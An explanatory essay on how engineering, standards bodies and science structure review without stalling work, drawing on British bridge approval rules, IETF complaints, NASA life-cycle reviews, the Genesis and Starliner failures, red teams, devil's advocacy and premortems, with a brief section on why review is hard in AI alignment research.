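# How engineering and science organize critique without stalling the work

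## What organized critique is for and how it can stall work

Organized critique means asking people other than the author to look for faults in a piece of work, under agreed rules, before anyone builds on it. Bridge engineers do this when a second firm checks a design, scientific journals when they send a manuscript to referees, and internet standards groups when they circulate a draft for comment. The main reason to do it is that errors cost less to fix on paper than after construction. But review takes time from busy people, can delay sound work, and can end in an approval that nobody should have trusted. The practical problem is to make criticism rigorous enough to find the faults while still getting the work finished.

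### Author, reviewer and decision authority

The author is the person or team whose plan, proof, code or design is under review. A reviewer is anyone asked or allowed to look for faults in it. The decision authority is the person or body that decides whether the work proceeds, changes or stops.

The British rules for road bridges keep these three roles unusually distinct, naming a designer (the author), a checker (the reviewer) and a technical approval authority (the decision authority). The rules date from the early 1970s, when bridges in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed during construction and the government tightened its procedure. The modern text is *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, since superseded), from National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and main roads.

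Suppose a firm wants to build a long bridge of unusual shape. It first writes a document called an approval in principle, which states the type of bridge, the materials and the methods of analysis. Detailed design begins only after the checker agrees to this document and the authority signs it. The checker later goes through the finished design, including the drawings and steel schedules. The authority judges only the criteria and methods, and doesn't read any calculations the designer sends with the proposal. It settles disagreements between the designer and the checker, but both remain responsible for the arithmetic even after it signs.

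The riskier the structure, the more independent the reviewer must be from the author. For the simplest structures, another engineer on the design team may do the check. The next category up needs a separate team, which may belong to the same firm, and the most demanding structures need a separate organization whose experience the authority has accepted. One person may hold two roles in a review. This is harmless for a small culvert, but it matters more when the reviewer is also the decision authority, because objecting to the work then means refusing to approve it.

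### False pass and false stop

A false pass lets flawed work through. A false stop halts or delays work that was sound.

The collapse of a footbridge at Florida International University is a clear example of a false pass. The bridge fell in March 2018, while still under construction, and killed six people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents in the United States, found that the probable cause was errors in the designer's load and capacity calculations, which an inadequate peer review had failed to detect. Construction Dive reported that the load on the joint that failed was almost double the designer's figure.

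When a reviewer wrongly stops a project, such as a bridge that should have been built, there is no visible failure, so people designing a review process easily forget this kind of error. Economists have included it in their models. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) compares two ways of using a pair of evaluators who are equally able and judge independently. Let *p* be the chance that one evaluator approves a given project. If approval from either evaluator is enough, the project goes ahead with probability *p*(2 − *p*). If both must approve, the probability falls to *p*².

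To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two evaluators each independently approve a good project 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If either approval is enough, 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones go ahead. If both must approve, those shares fall to 64% and 9%. Requiring both approvals therefore cuts the number of bad projects that go ahead by more than four fifths, but it also raises the share of good projects that are stopped ninefold, from 4% to 36%.

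Which rule is better depends on the stakes and on the share of projects that are good. The paper compares the rules by net output, α*x*₁*f*₁ − (1 − α)*x*₂*f*₂, where α is the share of projects that are good, *x*₁ the gain from a good one, *x*₂ the loss from a bad one, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the shares of good and bad projects that go ahead. With the numbers above, equal stakes and half the projects good, requiring both approvals yields 0.275 and accepting either yields 0.225. If three quarters of the projects are good, accepting either yields 0.59 and requiring both yields 0.46. If one bad project can kill people, *x*₂ outweighs everything else, and a second approval looks worth requiring.

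In the model, evaluators err independently, but two reviewers with the same training and blind spot will tend to miss the same fault. The second review then adds little protection but still causes delay. Improving each evaluator instead lowers both error rates at once, but it takes time. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, treats the timeliness of a decision as part of the problem of fallibility, along with the effort a person puts into making it. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) likewise lists the hours spent and the delay among the known drawbacks of deciding by committee.

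If a reviewer is blamed for passing flawed work but never for stopping sound work, the safest policy is to object to everything, because the only certain way to avoid passing flawed work is to pass nothing. A reviewer can follow this policy in good faith, since each extra demand looks prudent on its own.

Something like this seems to have happened at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the largely volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF had three levels of maturity for a standard, and specifications at the first level were supposed to be still in development. Davies (2004), in *IETF Problem Statement*, describes a vicious circle in which vendors deployed these first-level specifications as if they were finished. The steering group that approves standards appears to have responded by trying to make them ready for full use, which made approval harder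 at the stage meant for learning from trial, even though approval still did not require an implementation.

When delay is the error everyone can see, pressure to avoid it can instead lead managers to accept unresolved problems. In June 2024, several thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard, and NASA eventually brought the crew home on a different spacecraft. An independent investigation found that managers had accepted problems for flight that nobody fully understood, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). NASA wanted two independent ways of reaching the station, and its administrator said that advocacy for the programme had gone beyond reasonable bounds. He also blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule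 pressure and decision fatigue", as quoted in WLRN's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

An organization can alternate between adding scrutiny and cutting it. In an article on its own history, NASA (2013) compares this to a pendulum. Failures bring more attention to safety, and then cost pressure brings attacks on "red tape", including systems engineering. The pattern fits the incentives, but the evidence is suggestive rather than measured, because stopping sound work leaves little to count.

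### How stalling looks in practice

The IETF document is the most useful catalogue of stalling here because it summarizes participants' own complaints, drawn from some 750 contributions to a mailing list. Davies says explicitly that these are problems many participants believed existed, and the document does not try to rank them. It is good evidence of how participants experience stalling but poor evidence of how often it happens.

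Objections with no end date are the most familiar sign that critique is stalling work. Participants could reopen a closed issue and repeat the old discussion without adding anything new, sometimes because nobody had recorded the decision clearly and sometimes because they had lost the first time. Davies also describes "consensus by exhaustion", in which large volumes of dogmatic email drive out knowledgeable people who don't have time to answer it. The resulting agreement is unrepresentative, so someone soon has a legitimate reason to reopen it. Davies recognizes that a flat ban on reopening issues would not solve the problem, because new information sometimes does overturn a closed question.

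Critique can also stall work when the standards for approval come late. An author who set out to specify one interface might learn near the end that approval now required a complete system. Working groups often had poorly defined success criteria, failed to identify the issues they had to resolve before freezing the design, and kept refining solutions that were already adequate. When no one has written down what "good enough" means, there is no limit to what an objector can ask for or an anxious author can add.

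Work also stalled because people did not deliver promised reviews on time. The steering group's area directors, most of whom had other jobs, were supposed to read or at least skim every formal document the IETF produced. Some of the delay came from the order of the steps. *Reasons for delay* (2005), a message to an IETF mailing list, observes that nearly all late-stage drafts are eventually published, so some of the final checks could run alongside earlier ones instead of after them. Davies notes that working groups also sometimes used the steering group's delays to excuse their own slow work.

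The last sign is the hardest to see because it consists of ideas that nobody proposes, so a log of rejected proposals would not include them. *Part 2 - rant on LW culture about how to do research*, an undated post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss research on making AI systems act as intended, describes one person's experience of this. The writer absorbed a set of maxims from the forum: attack the hardest part first, and do not expect ordinary trial and error to suffice. As a result, the writer ended up "doing nothing or something just tangentially related". The writer presents these maxims as bad readings of other people's arguments, and one commenter replied that nothing in them discourages building on earlier work.

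### Approval as a formality

Reviewers can also provide every required signature while examining almost nothing. According to the NTSB's account of the contracts, the Florida footbridge had an independent peer reviewer, the firm Louis Berger, under an agreement with the designer. Equipment World's report of the NTSB's findings states that the firm lacked the required experience and that the state's transport department had not prequalified it for the work. The firm did not analyse the bridge at each stage of construction, explaining that this would have exceeded the budget and taken more time. According to the same report, the NTSB also faulted the state for not noticing that the reviewer was unqualified.

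A lack of objections can let unreviewed work through, just as a careless signature can. Davies reports that at many well-attended IETF meetings 5% or less of the participants had read the drafts under discussion, and that a final call for comments often drew little or no response. Approval after such a call shows only that nobody objected, when hardly anyone was in a position to object.

In other cases reviewers read the work and have objections, but these play no part in the decision. One person told the Starliner investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Others said the process filtered out input that conflicted with the desired outcome. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) had also found that organizational barriers at NASA stifled professional differences of opinion and that the agency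 relied on past success instead of testing.

An organization can suffer from stalling and empty approval at the same time, as the IETF did around 2004. Participants complained that arguments were endlessly reopened and documents were blocked, yet hardly anyone read the drafts. It is not obvious that more criticism would have led more people to read them, or that less would have stopped the stalling. The way criticism was organized was at fault at least as much as the amount of it.

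### Five choices in arranging a review

Anyone who sets up a review has to settle when critique happens, what it may address, what form objections take, how they are closed, and who decides.

Timing comes first because it determines how much work must be redone if the design is wrong. The British bridge rules place the first review point (a scheduled examination of the work before more is spent on it) ahead of detailed design, when changing the type of bridge means a redraft. In Florida the designer hired its reviewer later in the project. When cracks appeared in the joint, the designer's responsible engineer did not recognize their significance or obtain an independent review of the plan to address them.

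When people organize a review, the choice they most often neglect is its scope. Without a limit, a reviewer of one component can demand to see the whole system. The British authority may question the methods of analysis, the arrangements for maintenance or the effect on the environment, but it leaves the calculations to the checker, and each knows what the other is relying on.

The authority responds on the standard British document with agreement or rejection, subject to amendments and conditions that it writes down, so the author can act on the response. A mailing-list remark that an approach "has problems" gives the author much less to act on. It also leaves unclear whether the remark is a blocking objection, which stops the work until someone answers it.

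Closing an objection requires a disposition, a recorded answer that accepts the objection, rejects it with reasons, or defers it. A British designer who revises an approval in principle must mark every addition and deletion and take account of the authority's conditions, and both the designer and the checker must sign. Deviating from the agreed principles invalidates the approval, and the approval lapses if construction has not begun within three years. The IETF lacked known triggers like these for reopening settled matters.

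Finally, someone has to decide, and others have to be able to see that they did. IETF area directors managed working groups and guarded the quality of documents. Authors sometimes believed that one or two directors were blocking a draft without good reason or public justification. The only sanction was to recall the director, which almost nobody thought proportionate. It is hard to say whether the suspicion was fair in any given case, and the authors could not tell either without a stated reason.

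### Why alignment researchers ask the question

Objections can be especially hard to settle in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, act as their developers and users intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree on whether a result is any good. They argue that much alignment work is fuzzy because nobody can safely place an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results bear on the real question. It is easy to object that a test does not measure what matters, but hard to settle the objection without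 an agreed test of success. Some failures are easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) works on ten that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, though it too calls these measures proxies for misbehaviour in deployment. A LessWrong appeal, *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, invited the many people who had expressed a need for better review procedures to try reviewing alignment posts from 2021, and asked for suggestions on how such reviews should work.

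## Setting review points by project stage, as aerospace does

Spacecraft are hard to repair after launch, so their builders have to find mistakes on the ground. NASA divides each project into stages and schedules examinations called life-cycle reviews along the way, most of them just before the work becomes more expensive. NPR 7123.1D, the current edition of NASA's systems engineering rules, lists these reviews and has a table of entrance and success criteria for each (NASA, 2023). A project must meet the entrance criteria before a review can begin and the success criteria to pass it. NASA expects each project to adapt the criteria to its size, complexity and acceptable risk.

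### The sequence from concept to launch

The table below lists the main reviews in order and draws on two sources. *NASA* (2026) is the latest yearly assessment of NASA's largest projects by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. *Criteria for Flight and Flight Support Systems Lifecycle Reviews* (2009) is the review standard of Goddard Space Flight Center, one of the NASA centres that manage such projects.

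| Review | When it happens | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Mission concept review | Before formal planning begins | The need for the mission and the feasibility of the concept |
| System requirements and system definition reviews | Early planning | Whether the requirements and the proposed architecture fit the mission |
| Preliminary design review | End of planning | The preliminary design and the technologies it needs |
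| Critical design review | Late in detailed design | Whether the design performs as expected and is stable enough to build |
| System integration review | Just before assembly | Readiness to assemble and test the whole system |
| Operational readiness review | Late in testing | Readiness of hardware, software, people and procedures |
| Flight readiness review | Shortly before launch | Readiness to fly |

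The boards that hold these reviews advise senior officials, who must approve a project at a "key decision point" before it enters each new phase. NASA's associate administrator decides for the most expensive projects, typically those above $2 billion. For projects between $365 million and $2 billion, the associate administrator of the directorate concerned decides.

The order of the reviews also limits what a reviewer can usefully raise. Suppose a team is planning a probe to bring dust back from a comet. At the mission concept review, a reviewer can fairly ask whether the mission needs to return a sample. By the critical design review, the team has spent years on the return capsule, and the useful question is whether its parachute will open. A reviewer who still thinks the mission is a bad idea can raise that with the senior officials, since engineers can't fix it by changing a drawing.

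### What the two design reviews require

The preliminary design review comes just before NASA commits to a cost and a launch date. By then the team should have finished developing any new technology and completed a preliminary design. NASA rates technologies on a numbered scale of readiness, and level 6 means a team has demonstrated a representative prototype in a relevant environment. In 2024, GAO reported that nine of the 11 major projects with critical technologies had, by their own assessment, brought them to level 6 by this review.

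The current rules added two more conditions. By the preliminary design review, a project must have approved plans for integration (how it will assemble the parts into a working system) and for verification and validation (how it will show that the system meets its requirements and serves its purpose). The previous edition required the results of verification but set no date for the plan. A team must now decide, while the design is still cheap to change, how it will prove that the design works.

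Other criteria concern the conduct of the review. NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria*, a chapter of its software engineering handbook, repeats several of them for the requirements and definition reviews that come before preliminary design. The team must have responded to every request from the previous review and given participants the technical documents in advance. The technical team, the project manager and the review chair must also have agreed on the agenda and the success criteria. This last condition addresses a complaint from internet standards authors that they learned what approval required only when they sought approval.

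Under one criterion in the same chapter, a project's estimates of memory and other computing resources should fall within set margins at the software requirements review. If they don't, the project can still pass with an adequate plan to bring them within the margins by the preliminary design review.

After the preliminary design review, senior officials approve baselines for cost and schedule, which the project can then change only through a recorded procedure. If development costs are likely to grow by 15% or more, or a major milestone is likely to slip by six months or more, NASA must report to Congress and revise the plan. If cost growth exceeds 30%, the project needs a new baseline, and Congress must authorize it again for spending to continue beyond a specified time. Because these thresholds are set in advance, everyone knows what would justify reopening the plan.

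The critical design review determines whether the team can safely start building. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages many of NASA's robotic missions, describes its process in *Critical Design Review for Unmanned Missions* (1995). The review takes place before anyone fabricates or assembles the subsystems. By then the team should have completed all its engineering analyses and tested engineering models. The team presents a matrix that lists each functional requirement beside the evidence that the design complies. The board also checks the design against limits on mass, power and memory, and against the project's policy on single points of failure, where one fault can disable the system. After the review the team moves on to final design and fabrication, so a later change may require scrapping hardware as well as revising the design.

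When a project reaches a review without meeting every criterion, Goddard Space Flight Center leaves the judgement to each reviewer, who considers how critical the shortfall is, how simple the remedy looks and how likely it is to work. A rigid rule would stop projects over trivial shortfalls, but a board that wants to keep to a launch date can use this discretion to approve a project with a serious one.

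### Following one objection to its answer

Suppose a reviewer at the comet probe's critical design review notices that none of the planned tests would reveal a deceleration sensor mounted backwards. The reviewer drafts a request for action, which is a formal written request from the review panel for more information or work from the project team. In it, the reviewer asks the team to show by test that the sensor responds to deceleration in the right direction.

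Under JPL's procedure, the board sends a written report of its findings and recommendations to the manager who runs the work under review. The manager then writes to the convening authority, generally the next level of management up, explaining how each item will be handled. In this case the manager might agree to spin the sensor in a centrifuge, explain why an existing test already covers the point, or defer the test until the flight unit is ready. The objection is settled once the convening authority reviews and approves the answer.

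The request then comes up again at later reviews. At JPL, the agenda for a critical design review includes what became of the requests from the preliminary design review. Goddard Space Flight Center has its reviewers look at how requests from all earlier reviews were handled and at the status of the associated risks.

This record helps keep settled questions closed. A new reviewer who dislikes the sensor can read what the earlier board asked, how the manager answered and who accepted the answer. To reopen the question, the reviewer needs to show that the answer missed something or that the facts have changed. When people reargued old issues at the Internet Engineering Task Force, there was sometimes no such record.

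However, a response on file doesn't mean the problem has been fixed. Under NASA's software handbook, a project can pass its requirements review with actions outstanding if it has documented plans to resolve them. If nobody checks the plans later, the objection can be forgotten. The convening authority may also want the same launch date as the manager whose answers it approves. An engineer who still disagrees can use NASA's formal dissent procedure, which a later section covers along with the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

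### Whether early review pays

The usual argument for reviewing early is that errors become more expensive to fix as a project advances. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates the increase, counting the cost of fixing a requirements error while the team is still writing the requirements as one unit. Fixing the same error costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacturing, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation.

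The ranges come from three estimation methods, one of which used a hypothetical project. They support the claim that late fixes cost more, but the size of the increase remains very uncertain. The highest estimate for the operations phase is more than fifty times the lowest, and the lowest is well below the highest estimate for integration and testing. The study also assumes a system with both hardware and software, comparable to a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite, so a team that can correct a web service in an afternoon has no reason to expect the same figures.

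Even when repair costs rise over the course of a project, a review saves money only if it finds errors. Catching a requirements error during design, rather than during integration and testing, saves between 13 units (21 − 8) and 75 units (78 − 3). If the review costs *c* units and catches *q* such errors on average, it pays for itself when *q* times the saving exceeds *c*. A review that costs 5 units would therefore need to catch about 0.4 errors on average at the low end of the savings, and about 0.07 at the high end. Both thresholds would be higher if they included the cost of redesigning sound work after a mistaken objection.

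An early review also can't find an error that doesn't exist yet. At the mission concept review of the comet probe, nobody has drawn the circuit card that will hold the sensor, so no reviewer can see that the sensor is the wrong way round. This is a reason to spread reviews over a project's life and match each one to the decisions the team has just made.

GAO's audits offer some evidence from real projects. GAO concludes from its past work that maturing technologies before building the product can help reduce the cost increases and delays those technologies cause. However, projects with mature technology may have been easier to begin with, and the two effects are hard to separate. The finding also concerns technology at the preliminary design review, while the critical design review examines whether the whole design is settled. For that review, GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* has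 tracked measures such as how many projects released at least 90% of their engineering drawings. This count is useful to a review chair because it doesn't depend on how confidently a team presents its work.

Starting a project with immature technology can delay it, as NASA's lunar lander shows. GAO reports that NASA initially planned to avoid extensive technology development, but the contractors' proposals relied on some relatively immature technologies. As of May 2026, SpaceX had not demonstrated that it could store and transfer propellant in orbit, which its plan for landing astronauts requires. Key demonstrations were already more than a year late.

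Projects that go through a sequence of reviews can still exceed their budgets. GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined 53 major projects that had finished development or reached its final phase since 2009, and found that costs had grown by 15% or more in 23 of them. Three projects connected with Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, accounted for almost half of all the overruns. It is hard to say how much of the cost growth better reviews would have prevented. Reviews can't prevent every delay either. An Earth-observing satellite that NASA built with India was recently delayed after a different Indian launch failed, and no review of the satellite could have prevented that failure.

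### How Genesis passed its reviews

The Genesis spacecraft collected particles of the solar wind and brought them back to Earth in September 2004. JPL managed the mission, and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and its return capsule. Sensors called G-switches had to detect the capsule's deceleration in the atmosphere and start the timer for the parachutes. Inside each switch, deceleration should have pushed a mass against a spring and closed a circuit. According to NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report*, the design had the switches the wrong way round, so the masses could not compress their springs. The technicians had installed the switches exactly as the drawings showed. No parachute opened, and the capsule hit the Utah desert at 311 km/h.

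Genesis borrowed much of its design from Stardust, an earlier spacecraft whose builders had checked the same function in a centrifuge. Engineers call such borrowed equipment "heritage" hardware. But Genesis needed the equipment to do more than the Stardust version could, so engineers redesigned it. According to a separate NASA case study, they moved the G-switches, which had a good track record, to an untried position on a different circuit card.

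The team had planned a centrifuge test for Genesis too, but dropped it and compared the new drawings with Stardust's instead. The engineer who made the comparison specialized in electronics and lacked the background to read complex mechanical drawings. Project rules required a formal change request before anyone altered a verification method, and the engineer didn't file one. NASA's mishap board thought a change request or a technical memorandum would probably have led someone to examine the method critically.

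Managers had a chance to notice the problem at two management reviews, where the slides included a single line on the change. According to that line, the team had validated its approach to testing the avionics unit, the box of electronics in the return capsule, and had moved the work to a "unit test", with no separate test needed. Managers assumed that some other test would establish which way the switches faced, but the unit test checked only that current could flow through the circuit. Nobody later remembered any discussion of the line. The board judged that asking what it meant would most likely have exposed the problem.

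The critical design review of the avionics unit covered 148 pages of charts in four hours, or about 97 seconds a page. It produced no requests about the G-switches. Nobody with a view of the whole parachute sequence appears to have taken part in the unit's lower-level peer review. Several systems engineers had duties that might have included the switches, and each thought someone else was responsible for them.

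NASA also sent in an extra group of independent reviewers, called a Red Team. The group had three days to read the documents and meet the engineers for its June 2000 review, because managers didn't want to disturb the schedule. At a second round that October, one subgroup recommended working with the avionics subgroup on the system that would start the parachute deployment. The recommendation came close to identifying the problem, but nobody completed the action because the Red Team's procedure didn't require anyone to close it.

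The problem began earlier, with a requirement that told the designers to respond to "descending X axial deceleration" but included no figure or coordinate system to show which way that pointed. Lockheed Martin's systems engineers assumed that the designers would understand it, as Stardust's designers had. A labelled arrow on a diagram might have prevented the inversion, so Genesis is a good example of why late fixes cost so much. Despite the crash, the board expected scientists to recover enough material to meet most of the mission's goals.

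NASA's investigators already knew which component had failed when they judged what each review might have caught. They wrote that a more detailed design review or a longer Red Team review "might" have found the error, but they thought it likely that systems engineers would have detected it by reviewing the verification work critically. They stated without qualification that engineers would have verified the G-switches properly if the project's document on critical alignments had included them.

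### Warning signs before a review

JPL published its procedure for critical design reviews in 1995, and the agenda included inherited hardware. The Genesis capsule still crashed in 2004, so a review chair needs to look for signs that a project is following such a procedure in name only.

Misplaced trust in an inherited design is the clearest of these signs. Because they believed the Genesis electronics were heritage hardware, systems engineers reused the parachute requirement without reconsidering it, and reviewers paid less attention to the firing circuit. The project's budget reserve had fallen to 7.2% by its critical design review, and everyone involved considered this acceptable because so much of the design was supposedly proven. The board recommended reviewing inherited designs as thoroughly as new ones, partly because the original designer is usually not available to explain them.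 A chair can begin by asking for a list of every difference between the old and new applications, with the test that covers each one.

Another sign is a review date that stays fixed while the preparation for it shrinks. The three-day Red Team review was one example, and projects short of money or staff can still do the same thing today. GAO reports that DAVINCI, a planned mission to Venus, lost leading managers and engineers during NASA's staff reductions in 2025 and scaled back that year's planned risk-reduction work to keep its critical schedule milestones. This may have been a reasonable choice, and GAO doesn't report that DAVINCI held any review with its criteria unmet. But a board that later sees those milestones met should ask what the project gave up to meet them.

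A replaced or cancelled test deserves its own agenda item, with a named person to explain what the substitute can and cannot detect. NASA's board wanted every design review to examine "test as you fly" exceptions, where a test departs from actual flight conditions. It also wanted projects to notify the review chair of every substantive change made after a review, since an approval covers only the design the reviewers saw.

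The board recommended longer reviews rather than more of them. Each would last several days, and reviewers would read the analyses and design details instead of watching a slide presentation. The board also recommended a standing team to follow a project from start to finish. It found that Red Teams brought in late rarely had time to understand a project, and that their effect was typically "small or negative".

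## Attacking a plan before it is carried out

Reviewers at a NASA life-cycle review compare a design with criteria written in advance, but no list of criteria covers a fault nobody has thought of. People who have spent months on a plan may also find it hard to imagine it failing. Some organizations therefore ask people to attack a plan before it is carried out. The table below compares the usual ways of doing this.

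| Procedure | Who takes part | How long it lasts | What it produces | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder board | The speaker, and colleagues playing a hostile audience | Several hours, often on more than one day | Better answers and a list of weak points | When the real hearing or presentation begins |
| Red team | A group from outside the planning team | An afternoon to several months, though some teams are permanent | Written findings or the result of a simulated attack | When the team has reported to whoever commissioned it |
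| Devil's advocate | One member or subgroup, assigned to object | One meeting or a few | A critique that the group has to answer | When the group adopts, changes or drops the proposal |
| Premortem | The project team and its leader | Half an hour to two hours | A list of reasons for an imagined failure | When the leader has used the list to revise the plan |

### Murder boards

A murder board is a rehearsal in which colleagues question a proposal or speaker as harshly as they can. Nominees to the US Supreme Court rehearse this way before their Senate hearings, as Elena Kagan did in 2010. Aides gather what the nominee has written and work out what each senator is likely to ask. Colleagues then play the senators, and the nominee answers as if the hearing had begun. Afterwards they go over the weak answers, and the nominee tries again.

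A project team can do the same before a budget hearing. Suppose a colleague asks the manager of the comet probe how the team knows the parachute will open. Practice will help if the engineers have settled the question and the manager just explains it badly. But if nobody has run the test, practice will only make the manager sound more convincing, and the colleague should send the question back to the engineers. None of the experiments described below tested a murder board, so the case for using one rests on practitioners' experience.

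### Red teams

A red team is a group told to attack a plan or system as an opponent would. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) covers a wider range of activities. The UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook* notice, which recommends the guide to other departments, defines red teaming as independently applying structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone make a better decision or produce something more robust. According to the government's announcement, *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), the first part of the handbook is for anyone who has to solve problems or make decisions, and only the second part is for organizations considering a formal red team.

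The person who commissions a formal red team typically starts by naming the decision at stake and giving the team the plan and the evidence behind it. Team members list the assumptions the plan depends on and look for any that could be false. If the plan has a human opponent, they also work out what that opponent would do, and may act it out in a simulation. They then report to the commissioner, who decides what the planners must change.

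Planners have little reason to pass on criticism of their own work, so it matters who receives it. In Britain, a permanent office of net assessment and challenge gives independent advice to the Defence Secretary, according to the civil service blog Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). But independence isn't enough by itself, since the Genesis spacecraft's independent Red Team still missed the reversed switches.

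### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military ran a very large war game called Millennium Challenge to try out new ways of fighting. It combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the red team, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf region. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them. He then struck first with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats, and sank much of the American fleet in the simulation.

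The controllers restored the fleet and continued the game with tighter limits on the red team. Van Riper gave up his command before the end and complained that the organizers had scripted the outcome. The officials in charge replied that they still had other concepts to test.

The officials had a reasonable case for restarting, since thousands of people were taking part and stopping after the first attack would have wasted most of the exercise. But restarting did not justify ignoring the first result. The red team had found a way to defeat the fleet, and the American side's later success against a more tightly restricted opponent did not refute that finding.

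The organizers of such an exercise can prepare for an early defeat by agreeing that the first result will stand as a finding and that someone must answer it in writing. The answer might be that the simulation was unrealistic, perhaps because real boats could not have carried such heavy missiles. That would be a legitimate reason to reject the finding, and others could check it. The controllers could then restore the fleet and continue, as long as the final report described the two runs separately.

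### Appointing someone to disagree

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against a proposal. The group first writes down its recommendation and the assumptions behind it. The advocate then presents a critique, and the group answers, gathers any missing information and decides what to do. In dialectical inquiry, a related method, the critic also presents a counterproposal, usually based on different assumptions, and the group debates both proposals.

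Several laboratory experiments, including one by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan in 1986, have compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus discussion. By the end of the decade, the research suggested that groups using either method made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) looked for the reason by comparing each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member. The consensus groups did not, so they seem to have gained little from working together.

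Other reviews of the research reach similar conclusions. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 review of the experiments found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, state that both techniques improve group performance compared with approaches that rely on experts and involve no conflict. These comparisons show only that some challenge is better than none.

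The choice between the two methods is less clear. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry but took longer to finish their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies, and dialectical inquiry left them better placed for the long term than either devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry, unlike in earlier experiments.

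Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, argues that an appointed critic is a poor substitute for a real one. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she writes that people want the stimulating effects of dissent without the conflict or dislike that comes with it. Her team tested this by having groups hear the same arguments from either someone who held the view or someone assigned to argue it. In an experiment published in 2001, they also varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and, if so, whether it matched the assigned role. The sincere dissenter did better than the devil's advocate in every condition, as measured by the number and quality of solutions participants produced.

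An earlier experiment by the team suggests why. People who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly believes something different stimulates your thinking, but that you cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

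Nemeth's results are compatible with the earlier experiments, because those mostly compared an appointed critic with no critic. An appointed critic can be better than none and still worse than a colleague who thinks the plan is wrong. A chair should therefore look first for someone who already has doubts and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody does. But people with doubts often keep them to themselves.

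### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to make it easier for people to voice their doubts. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a session that begins after the team has heard the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out a different reason until the group has recorded them all. After the session, the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

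An ordinary request for comments can leave doubts about a plan unspoken. McDermott (2023), a researcher at the non-profit MITRE, attended a class in which Klein gave participants time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away. In a premortem, the leader has already declared the plan a failure, so a participant who points out a fault is following instructions and doesn't appear disloyal.

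In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and according to Klein the project was highly successful.

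Klein supports the method by citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He credits it with showing that people become 30% better at correctly explaining a future outcome if they picture it as having happened, a figure that writers on management often repeat. Collins, in *The premortem*, compares this claim with the original study and finds that the figure refers to the number of reasons people gave. Those who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

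Suppose a person would normally list ten ways the comet probe could fail and now lists thirteen. The three extra items might include the backwards sensor, or they might be three kinds of bad weather. To find out whether people correctly identified the reasons, a researcher would have to compare their lists with what went wrong.

### What the premortem experiments measured

Most later experiments measured how confident people felt about a plan. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. They divided the students among five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

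In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to evaluate a plan to respond to a university security breach by requiring a password change within five days. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (*p* = 0.024). In a second experiment with 43 students, the effects of individual and group premortems on confidence did not differ significantly, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

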